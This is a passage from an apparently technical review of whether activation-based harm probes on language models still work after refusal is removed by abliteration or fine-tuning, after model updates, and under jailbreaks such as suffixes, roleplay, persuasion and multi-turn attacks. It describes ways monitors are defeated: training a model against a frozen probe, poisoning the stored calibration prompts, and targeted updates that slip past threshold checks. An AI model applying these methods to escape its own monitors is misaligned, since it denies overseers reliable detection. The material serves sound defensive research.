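| 1.32 | 0.825 | 16% |

Under this assumption, abliterating Llama would lower AUROC by less than 0.01 but recall by about 16 points. Llorente-Saguer's results show the same pattern in a milder form. The real figures would probably be worse, since the separations are somewhat inflated. Separation also depends on the layer. The chat model's separation of 5.67 came from layer 13, where the abliterated model's was only 2.42. The abliterated model's separation of 3.33 came from a different layer.

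The token position may explain why Messenger found a larger change than Llorente-Saguer. As explained earlier, if we ignore indirect effects, deleting a direction at an angle θ to the harmful-minus-harmless difference shrinks the difference to sin θ of its original length, and the cosine similarity between the old and new differences is also sin θ. For Llorente-Saguer's angle of about 73 degrees at the request's tokens, the expected cosine similarity is 0.96, with almost no loss of length. In his abliterated models, the harmful-minus-harmless direction actually rotated by 11 to 42 degrees, which corresponds to cosine similarities of 0.98 to 0.74.

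A cosine similarity of 0.30, as in Messenger's Llama model, would require the harmful-minus-harmless difference at the last token to be only 17 degrees from the refusal direction, so the edit would have removed most of that difference. The results at layer 13 fit this explanation reasonably well. The cosine similarity there was 0.55, so the difference should have shrunk to 55% of its length, and the separation fell to 43% of its original value.

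This suggests that part of the separation in a chat model comes from the refusal it is about to give. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), another audit of edited models, measures an activation gap tied to the refusal direction. Removing refusal along that direction reduced the gap to about zero, and a safety classifier then judged 75% of the model's replies unsafe. The audit similarly concludes that the gap shows whether the refusal mechanism is present, not whether the model represents harm. A harm probe that reads another direction or position could therefore still work when the gap is near zero.

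But refusal can't account for all of the separation Messenger measured. The abliterated Gemma model complied with every harmful request and DarkIdol with 97% of them, yet both kept separations above 4.5. Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was only moderate, at −0.55.

The base-model results also suggest that a small separation does not prove the information is missing. Messenger's two base models had separations of 0.69 and 0.48, while Llorente-Saguer's four had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987. The two studies tested different models, but differences in their methods could also explain the contrast. AMS uses 16 pairs of closely matched prompts and reads one token. Llorente-Saguer used 100 examples of each kind, drawn from collections that differ in topic and style as well as harm, and read every token of the request.

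### Moral content after refusal is removed

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* includes a removal test on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction at the last prompt token and removed it from the attention and feed-forward output matrices of one layer, which was layer 19 in OLMo-3, 14 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Llama-3.1. After the edit, the study trained new probes for moral content and asked each model to judge 48 moral scenarios:

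| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy of newly trained moral probes | Accuracy of the model's moral judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 100% → 100% | 75% → 60.4% |

Moral content clearly remained readable in all three models. But these probes distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text, not harmful requests from harmless ones. They also scored 100% before the edit, so they have the same ceiling problem as the OLMo-3 test described earlier.

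After the edit, Llama-3.1 judged 29 of the 48 scenarios correctly, down from 36 (75%), while the probes still scored 100%. Removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%, so the drop was specific to the refusal direction. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, accuracy fell by 8 points, although the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. Either the edit weakened the model's moral information and the probes' task was too easy to show the loss, or the information stayed intact and the model used it less well.

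Editing a single layer is also a milder test than abliterating a whole model, because a probe can still use what the other layers write along the refusal direction.

Removing the refusal direction from one layer at run time does not always have the same effect as removing it from that layer's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted OLMo-3's refusal direction from the whole residual stream after one layer, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those changes were from complying to refusing. A probe that still detected harm after this intervention would therefore not have been tested on a model without refusal.

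In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the study, no single direction removed most refusals while keeping the replies coherent. A direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and one taken from the last token of the model's reasoning reversed none. A third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the replies incoherent.

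## Does a probe fitted before the model was changed still work afterwards?

An operator who installs a harm probe fits its weights and sets its threshold using the model as it is then. If someone later removes the model's refusal, the probe keeps its old weights and threshold. Refitted probes show that harm information usually remains in the activations, but a frozen probe could still miss it, either because its weights no longer match the direction that represents harm or because its threshold is no longer right.

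AUROC can show that a probe's weights point the wrong way, but it doesn't depend on the threshold. Checking whether the old threshold still works requires counting the alarms it produces.

In most tests so far, frozen probes kept ranking prompts well, though their thresholds often stopped working. But nearly all of these tests changed the model by further training rather than by deleting a refusal direction.

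### Fine-tuning that removes refusal

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model's weight matrices. After training on 100 examples, every model's refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%.

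Before the fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes at four depths in each model, reading the last token before the reply. They trained the probes on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, all from PKU-SafeRLHF. They avoided the usual pairing of AdvBench with Alpaca because a classifier that only counts words can separate those two with an AUROC of 0.992. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to the same prompts in the fine-tuned model. Six models, four depths and three training runs gave 72 results.

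The frozen probes had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995. In 67 of the 72 cases they did better than a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, whose AUROC was about 0.84. Accuracy at the old threshold was much worse, ranging from 0.50 to 0.95, and it was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 cases. Since half the prompts were harmful, a probe that gives every prompt the same label would get 0.50.

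The main cause was a shift in the scores. For each case, Lee and colleagues measured how far the average score had moved, in standard deviations of the original scores. The further it had moved, the less accurate the old threshold tended to be (rank correlation −0.80).

Low accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Another of their tests, with 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, helps distinguish the two. At some layers of Tulu-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B, accuracy was only 0.33 or 0.34. A probe that flags nothing would score 0.33 on this set, and a probe that ranks prompts well can hardly score so low in any other way. In those cases, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had disabled both refusal and the installed probe, although the activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

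### Moving the threshold

If the ranking survives, an operator can try to repair the probe by moving its threshold. This doesn't require new harmful examples. Lee and colleagues ran 100 harmless prompts through each fine-tuned model, set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded, and tested the probe on the 200 harmful prompts and the other 100 harmless ones. These were the accuracies in three of the models, over three training runs:

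| Depth of the layer | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 45% | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

If 5% of harmless prompts raise an alarm, a probe with an accuracy of 0.97 catches 98% of harmful prompts, one with 0.73 catches 62%, and one with 0.45 catches only 20%. The repair therefore worked well in early layers of OLMo-2 and poorly in some later layers. In Llama, it raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in the other four.

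These figures are somewhat inflated because Lee and colleagues tested the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them on. For Llama, they also ran a test with separate prompts for fitting the probe, setting the threshold and measuring the result. In that test, AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, and moving the threshold raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) from 0.602 to 0.713. With false-positive rates between 4% and 9%, this means the probe caught about half of the harmful prompts at the new threshold.

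Moving the threshold can also make a probe less accurate if the probe did not need correcting. On a Llama model fine-tuned with harmless data, this lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points.

### What this says about abliteration

Lee and colleagues removed refusal by fine-tuning rather than directional ablation, so the activations could shift in many directions. When they copied the original Llama's full activations into the fine-tuned model at a layer about halfway through, the fine-tuned model refused again. Restoring only the component along the original refusal direction brought back little of the refusal. Fine-tuning had evidently changed more in that model than the component that abliteration would delete.

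As a control, Lee and colleagues fitted new probes on three base models that had not been trained to refuse. The AUROCs were between 0.907 and 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models made from them. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining rather than safety training, which makes it less surprising that the separation persists after the model stops refusing. It also means that a high AUROC in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that any of its safety training remains.

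### Ordinary updates also move the threshold

Frozen probes can fail even when nobody is trying to remove refusal. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied what happens when a developer replaces a model with a newer release and the operator keeps the old probe. They fitted linear probes on the older model, set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, and applied the same probes and thresholds to the newer model. Their main comparison has 18 cases from 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

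They say that a threshold fails closed if the false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open if it falls to half or less. Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed between those limits. These are some of the results:

| Update | New false-positive rate relative to old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
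| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 times | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3 8B chat to Llama-3.1 8B chat | 2.3 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average ratio across many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates.) In the last row, the probe's recall fell by half. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 cases, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed both problems.

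Nine of the ten cases that failed closed were updates from a base model. In seven of those nine, the newer model was a chat model, and Shire and Kim gave it the prompt without its chat template. This unusual input may itself have moved the scores, so these cases may overstate the effect of chat training. Updates from one chat model to another changed the false-positive rate less, though Mistral was a clear exception.

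AUROC doesn't always hold up this well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes across a wide range of fine-tuning runs. With LoRA, the median AUROC fell by 0.037, and in 43% of cases it fell by at least 0.05, Duan's threshold for a large drop. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the median by at most 0.006. Shire and Kim found a median drop of only about 0.009 in their own LoRA runs and have no explanation for the difference. In Duan's tests, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

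The content of the training data seems to matter more than its amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral base model on Alpaca's everyday instructions and, separately, on PKU-SafeRLHF as safety training. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with Alpaca and 21 times with PKU-SafeRLHF. More steps did not make this worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and sometimes got the opposite result, a probe that almost never flagged anything. Scores may rise when training makes a model more cautious and fall when it makes the model more compliant. However, the two studies used different models and probes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

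### Checking an old threshold without new labels

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only the harmless prompts the operator used to set the threshold. The operator runs them through the new model and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probe's scores before and after the update. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the false-positive rate at a threshold T is Q((T − μ)/σ), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The check compares the two estimated rates:

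G = Q((T − μ_new)/σ_new) / Q((T − μ_old)/σ_old)

It raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 gives 1% false positives. An update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The threshold is now 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false positive rate is 4.8% and G is 4.8. If the update shifts and stretches the harmful scores in the same way, AUROC stays the same.

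Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check flagged 92% of the thresholds that had failed and passed 90% of those that had not failed. A rule based on large drops in AUROC flagged 2% of the failures. Counting how many of the stored prompts trigger an alarm after the update worked about as well as the formula.

The false-positive rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. In the 22 cases where the rate clearly changed, the changes in mean and standard deviation together predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 17. The change in mean alone did so in only nine.

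The check uses only harmless prompts, so it can miss a probe's failure after someone removes a model's refusal. It would raise a warning in the earlier worked example of ablation, because deleting the direction reduced the spread of the harmless scores from 1 to 0.8 and so cut the estimated false-positive rate to about 0.2%. But if the harmless prompts all had almost no component along the deleted direction, their scores would barely change, and the harmful scores could fall below the threshold without any warning.

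Shire and Kim deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They trained model updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm while leaving its scores on other prompts unchanged. They tried three categories, and for one of them, three of five training runs reduced recall on that category by at least ten percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the new check. Testing the probe on a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the loss each time, but they designed that test after seeing the results of the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it.

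Resetting the threshold on the stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases examined. Recall did not always recover. For the Mistral base model and its chat successor, recall ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. Resetting also depends on protecting the stored prompts from tampering. If an attacker hides ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000 harmless ones, those ten use up the entire 1% false-positive allowance, and the new threshold is higher than every harmless prompt's score. With the threshold set this way, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

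Another possible repair is to fit a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. The mapping preserved AUROC, which had hardly fallen before the repair. With the more flexible of two kinds of map, the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

### Rotated directions that remain readable

An update can also rotate the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, so that the old probe's weights no longer line up with it. Tsatsos measured this in four families of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He trained a probe on each base model with XSTest, then applied it unchanged to two models built from that base, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. Distillation here means fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of answers written by a stronger model.

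The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, another collection of prompts. Larger rotations did not come with larger drops in AUROC.

Geometry explains part of this. If harmful and harmless activations form two round clouds of equal size and the direction separating them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. A 30-degree turn leaves 87%, which would reduce a separation of 2 standard deviations to 1.73 and lower AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.890. The probes Tsatsos tested kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. Some of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

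Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of retraining rather than a sign that the models' treatment of harm had changed.

The threshold again did worse than the ranking. Tsatsos used logistic regression's default threshold, a score of zero, and did not set it for any target rate. Of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Changing the prompts mattered at least as much as changing the model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, even on the base models.

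### Training a model against its own probe

In all of these cases, any damage to the probe was accidental or came from a deliberate change to a single category of harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that directly optimizes a probe's score, with the aim of making models safer. The researchers started with an abliterated Llama 3 8B and with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had never learned to refuse, and used a harm probe as the only training signal.

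The probe scored each token of the model's replies. At every step, the researchers generated new replies and adjusted the model to push the replies' scores to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. The researchers ran one version of the experiment with the probe frozen and another in which they kept training it on fresh activations as the model changed.

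Training with a frozen probe fully achieved the intended probe scores, but the model kept giving harmful answers. The model's average score on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a shorter account of this line of work, describes the activations as shifting across a fixed boundary while harm stayed linearly encoded, so a new probe could still find it.

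When the probe was updated as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common, but the models seldom refused outright. The trained Llama answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other replies were garbled. Probes fitted from scratch after training could still detect harm. Their AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.90 for the Llama models, compared with 0.89 before training, and 0.85 and 0.87 for the Mistral models, compared with 0.88.

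Removing the refusal direction from these models a second time changed their StrongREJECT scores by at most 0.07, while the same edit raised an ordinary Llama 3 8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76. Their safer behaviour evidently didn't depend on the direction that abliteration targets.

The frozen-probe result is a worst case. Someone who abliterates a model normally computes a refusal direction without knowing what probe an operator uses, and the procedure does not search for activations that the probe will miss. But the result shows that a model can behave harmfully and keep a readable harm signal while an old probe still scores it as harmless. Harmless scores from a frozen probe are weak evidence of safety if the person who changed the model could have trained against that probe.

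### The experiment that is missing

Llorente-Saguer ran the closest test of a frozen probe on abliterated models. He fitted a new direction on each version of his small models, and also applied directions from one version to another. Although abliteration had rotated the direction, using the chat model's direction on the abliterated model lowered AUROC by at most 0.003 compared with using the abliterated model's own. AUROC measures only ranking, and by that measure a probe fitted before abliteration worked almost as well as one fitted afterwards.

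He also applied the base model's direction to the abliterated model, which adds the effects of chat training to those of abliteration:

| Family | Rotation, base to chat | Rotation, chat to abliterated | Recall on abliterated model, base direction | Difference from recall with its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18° | 21° | 47.9% | −3.1 points |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 17° | 11° | 76.7% | −1.8 points |
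| Llama-3.2 1B | 39° | 42° | 73.3% | +3.1 points |
| Gemma-3 1B | 73° | 26° | 10.0% | −61.2 points |

Gemma-3 is the only clear failure, and the main cause was chat training, which rotated the direction substantially. The base direction's recall was already down to 17.5% on the chat model, before abliteration. The base direction still had an AUROC of 0.900 on the abliterated Gemma, another case in which a nearly useless probe had a respectable AUROC.

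These results don't show whether a probe's old threshold still works after the model is changed. Llorente-Saguer kept the probe's direction fixed but set a new 1% threshold on each model to calculate recall. He also applied the probe to the tokens of the bare request, where removing a refusal direction taken from the template position should do little damage.

No published study appears to have fixed a harm probe and its threshold on a chat model, deleted only the refusal direction, and measured recall and false positives at that threshold. Existing results don't settle what such a study would find. If all prompts share a component along the deleted direction, the deletion could shift every score but leave the ranking intact, much as fine-tuning did in the models Lee and colleagues tested. Abliteration deletes only one direction, though, so if the probe's weights are nearly perpendicular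 to it, the original threshold might still work.

A useful version of the experiment would probe activations at both the instruction position and the template position. It would need a control that deletes a random direction, a refitted probe to distinguish lost information from a misplaced threshold, and several thousand harmless prompts to measure a 1% false-positive rate reliably.

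## Do jailbreak prompts that suppress refusal also silence the probe?

Unlike abliteration, which deletes a direction from the model, a jailbreak prompt changes only the input text. Every direction is still available, but the changed text produces different activations, which may contain a weaker refusal signal, a weaker harm signal, or both.

A jailbreak prompt can move activations in any direction, so it can lower the score of any probe, even one perpendicular to the refusal direction. We therefore can't predict a jailbreak's effect on a probe from the math of deleting the refusal direction. Whether the score drops depends on the kind of jailbreak and on which tokens' activations the probe uses.

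### Text added after the request

In the 2024 experiment described earlier, which tested one small model and one optimized suffix, Arditi and colleagues found that the suffix weakened the refusal signal at the last token. They traced the drop to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful requests wrote much less along it after the researchers added the suffix, and their attention moved from the request's tokens to the suffix's. Random suffixes had much less effect.

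The suffix seems to stop the model from carrying harm information forward to the point where it refuses or complies. The suffix can't erase that information from the request's tokens, because those tokens come before it. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

Adding a suffix to a request can lower a probe's average score across tokens, but it cannot lower the highest token score. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 request tokens a score of 3 and each of 20 suffix tokens a score of −1. The suffix lowers the average from 3 to 1, but the highest score stays at 3. Added text can raise the highest score, though, so long harmless prompts may cause more false alarms if the probe uses that score. A suffix can also lower the score of a probe applied only at the end of the message, because the token it scores now belongs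 to the suffix.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* points out that attacks on the start of the reply don't change what a prompt-side probe reads, because the whole prompt comes before the altered text and its activations are identical with and without the attack. In a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, one such attack cut refusal from 100% to 15%, while a probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 1.00. A probe can still miss a harmful request. The study's probe flagged 97% of AdvBench-style prompts, but only 49% of unsafe prompts with different phrasing.

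### Latent Guard

Other jailbreaks reword the request or put text before it, which can change the activations on the request itself. Zhao and colleagues tested several kinds with their detector, Latent Guard. It uses the same difference between two cosine similarities as their grouping experiment, with the average instruction-position activations of 100 harmful requests and of 100 harmless requests as reference points. Latent Guard averages this difference over all layers to get a score, Δ, and flags a prompt when Δ is positive.

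Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta with eight billion parameters that reads the text. They used only jailbreak prompts that had succeeded, so refusal had failed on all of them. Each cell gives Llama Guard 3's accuracy first and Latent Guard's second:

| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with optimized suffixes | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 91.0% | 97.8% / 100.0% |
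| Jailbreaks using persuasion | 0.0% / 41.6% | 6.8% / 65.0% | 17.8% / 75.0% |
| Jailbreaks using ready-made templates | 76.0% / 100.0% | 50.0% / 100.0% | 91.4% / 53.5% |
| Plain harmful requests the model answered | 45.5% / 93.9% | 37.3% / 59.3% | 59.4% / 54.6% |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 84.4% / 100.0% | 50.0% / 78.5% | 50.0% / 91.6% |

In eight of nine cases, Latent Guard caught more than half of the jailbreaks that the models failed to refuse. Its advantage over Llama Guard 3 was largest on persuasion jailbreaks. On Qwen2, however, it missed nearly half of the template jailbreaks, most of which Llama Guard 3 caught.

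Latent Guard had trouble detecting persuasion prompts because some of them made Δ negative, which means they had lowered the harm signal as well as refusal. The other two kinds of prompt generally pushed a similar score for refusal, measured at the template position, below zero, but Δ stayed high for some of them.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the average Δ on those requests hardly changed. Lee and colleagues got worse results with frozen probes at the template position, whose thresholds often failed after similar training. The difference in position may explain this, although Zhao and colleagues report that their refusal score was also fairly stable. Another possible reason is that cosine similarities ignore changes in activation length, which can shift an ordinary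 linear probe's scores.

### A retest on fifteen models

Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters and got much weaker results. They tested it on 2,248 reworded requests. Some were harmful, with unusual spelling or style, persuasive framing or jailbreak wording. Others were harmless but contained jailbreak wording or alarming words. On familiar kinds of prompts, activation detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On the reworded ones, Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a classifier that only counts words and word pairs.

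Mishra and colleagues also treated the model's own refusal as a detector. In the median model, it flagged 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. They then set the threshold of every other detector so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the instruction position | 23% |
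| Latent Guard at the template position | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Llama Guard 3 did better than the original Latent Guard in every model. It also ranked persuasively framed prompts better, which reverses Zhao and colleagues' result. They had compared the two detectors at fixed thresholds, where a detector can catch more jailbreaks simply by flagging more prompts of every kind. Comparing the detectors at the same false-alarm rate removes that advantage.

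At the template position, Latent Guard caught more than refusal did, but its score largely followed the model's decision. Mishra and colleagues tested this on prompts that one model refused and another answered, measuring whether each model's score matched its own behavior. Their statistic is 0 for a score that depends only on the prompt. It was 0.45 for a model's own estimated probability of opening with a refusal, while Latent Guard's median was 0.04 at the instruction position and 0.23 at the template position.

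This matters most for prompts that get past refusal. The template version flagged 94% of the reworded harmful prompts that a typical model refused, but only 18% of those the model answered. Even the 18% may overstate this version's value as a second safeguard, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that didn't use the stock phrases.

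Some of Latent Guard's failures on persuasive prompts come from its detector rather than from a loss of information. Persuasive framing lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, even with more training data. The framing did not reduce the accuracy of a linear probe trained at the same position on 2,000 examples of each class. Across all the reworded prompts, however, this probe caught only about as many harmful requests as the model refused.

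### Harm signals that fade before the reply

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured how much of the harm signal survives at each position. The study paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and put both into the same roleplay setting. Across four models, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without roleplay and were at most 10.4% with it.

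Let r be the harmful-minus-harmless difference in average activations for plain requests, and d the same difference under roleplay. The share of the original signal that remains is

ρ = (d · r) / (r · r)

A ρ of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along it. For requests where roleplay had overcome refusal, ρ in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 on the request's tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 on the template tokens just before the reply.

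Suppose a probe's weights point along r, and its scores for harmful and harmless plain requests are normally distributed and 4 standard deviations apart at both positions. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is then 95%. Recall falls to 79% if 78% of the gap remains, and to 3% if 12% remains. These figures assume that the spread of the scores stays the same and that the operator resets the threshold on harmless roleplay.

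Even when the model still refused under roleplay, ρ before the reply was only 0.26 to 0.30, which would give a recall of about 11% in this example. A template-position probe could therefore miss roleplay prompts that the model still refuses.

Chowdhury and colleagues also added the missing difference back to the template tokens. At the best settings, this restored refusal on every request, so the loss of signal at those tokens helps cause compliance. They chose those settings using the same requests they tested on, which probably inflates the result. In most of the models, the roleplay prompts lacked a system message that the plain prompts had. Gemma had no system message with either type of prompt and showed the same pattern, with ρ at 0.80 on the request and 0.11 before the reply.

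### Jailbreaks that suppress harm, refusal or both

*HARC*, published in July 2026, compared three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers measured the harmfulness direction at the instruction position and the refusal direction at the template position, then measured similar directions during the reply. In layer 27 of Llama, successful jailbreaks had these average effects:

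| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A probe at the instruction position should still detect the persona prompts but could miss rewritten requests and requests disguised as code. For rewritten requests, the harm signal returned once the model began to produce harmful text. For requests disguised as code, the signal rose above the level of harmless replies, but less clearly.

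The rewriting result is surprising because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. But layer 27 of 32 is one of the late layers that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search, and a direction in those layers may represent only a refusal's wording. The reply results may also overstate how well a deployed probe would work, because the researchers measured each kind of jailbreak at the reply token where its signal peaked.

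### Training a model to link harm and refusal

If a jailbreak can suppress one signal without the other, a developer could try to make them rise together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, does this by fine-tuning. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the instruction-position activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between the template-position activation and the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

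max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level both similarities should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm at 0.6 and p_ref at 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the training penalizes any positive similarity instead.

The method applies a matching penalty to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that harm the model represents late can still lead to refusal. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's. Because the directions change during training, the method recomputes them every 200 steps.

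HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 15.7% in Llama, but the model then refused 23.9% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 3.5% after HARC. Part of this difference may come from HARC's term that preserves answers to harmless prompts.

The training helped least against code-disguised requests, whose success rate fell from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These prompts produce almost no signal along either direction, so the training has little to strengthen. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the protection.

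Coupling could also make a harm probe more vulnerable to abliteration. The harmfulness and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers, so removing the refusal direction would also remove more of the signal a harm probe uses. The researchers designed HARC to resist jailbreak prompts, not edits to the weights.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

In September 2026, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* reported testing three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three methods of spreading a harmful request over several turns. The researchers fitted harm directions on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals, then tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another source.

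Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, especially in the middle and late layers. The harm directions were only weakly aligned with the stand-in for refusal, a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. These attacks therefore don't seem to work by steadily hiding harm from the model.

A probe can benefit from this only if the model's input includes the earlier turns. Removing the conversation history or compressing it into one message generally lowered AUROC. Directions fitted on single requests were also less reliable than those fitted on the final turns of conversations. Directions fitted on one attack method worked less well on another, and directions from different methods had low to moderate cosine similarity.

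The study measured correlations, so it doesn't establish why the attacks succeed. The harmful goal may just be more explicit in later turns, which would also make those turns easier to detect from the text.

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the model's activations on the tokens of its harmful reply. These activations were closer to those of harmless examples than harmful ones when the model had the whole conversation as input, but formed a separate cluster when it had only the last turn.

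Both results can be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the replies along a few main directions fitted on single-turn examples, so harm could still be readable along another direction. They also studied only a few conversations. Still, their result suggests that a reply probe trained on single requests may miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

### Safety features that a jailbreak turns down

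A jailbreak can also weaken refusal by suppressing specific parts of the model's internal response to harm. Swain and Dutta (2026) studied this in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, using transcoders on five small models. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate a whole feed-forward step. They looked for features more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then switched them off one at a time. Switching off a single feature changed as many as 82.5% of the tested refusals to compliance. In one model, some of these features responded to particular kinds of request, such as those for confidential information.

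Active features can suppress other features. When Swain and Dutta rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, this suppression rose two- to fourfold for the features their method ranked highest, and those features became up to 80% less active. But in Qwen3 8B, only six of the ten features they examined became less active, while the other four became more active.

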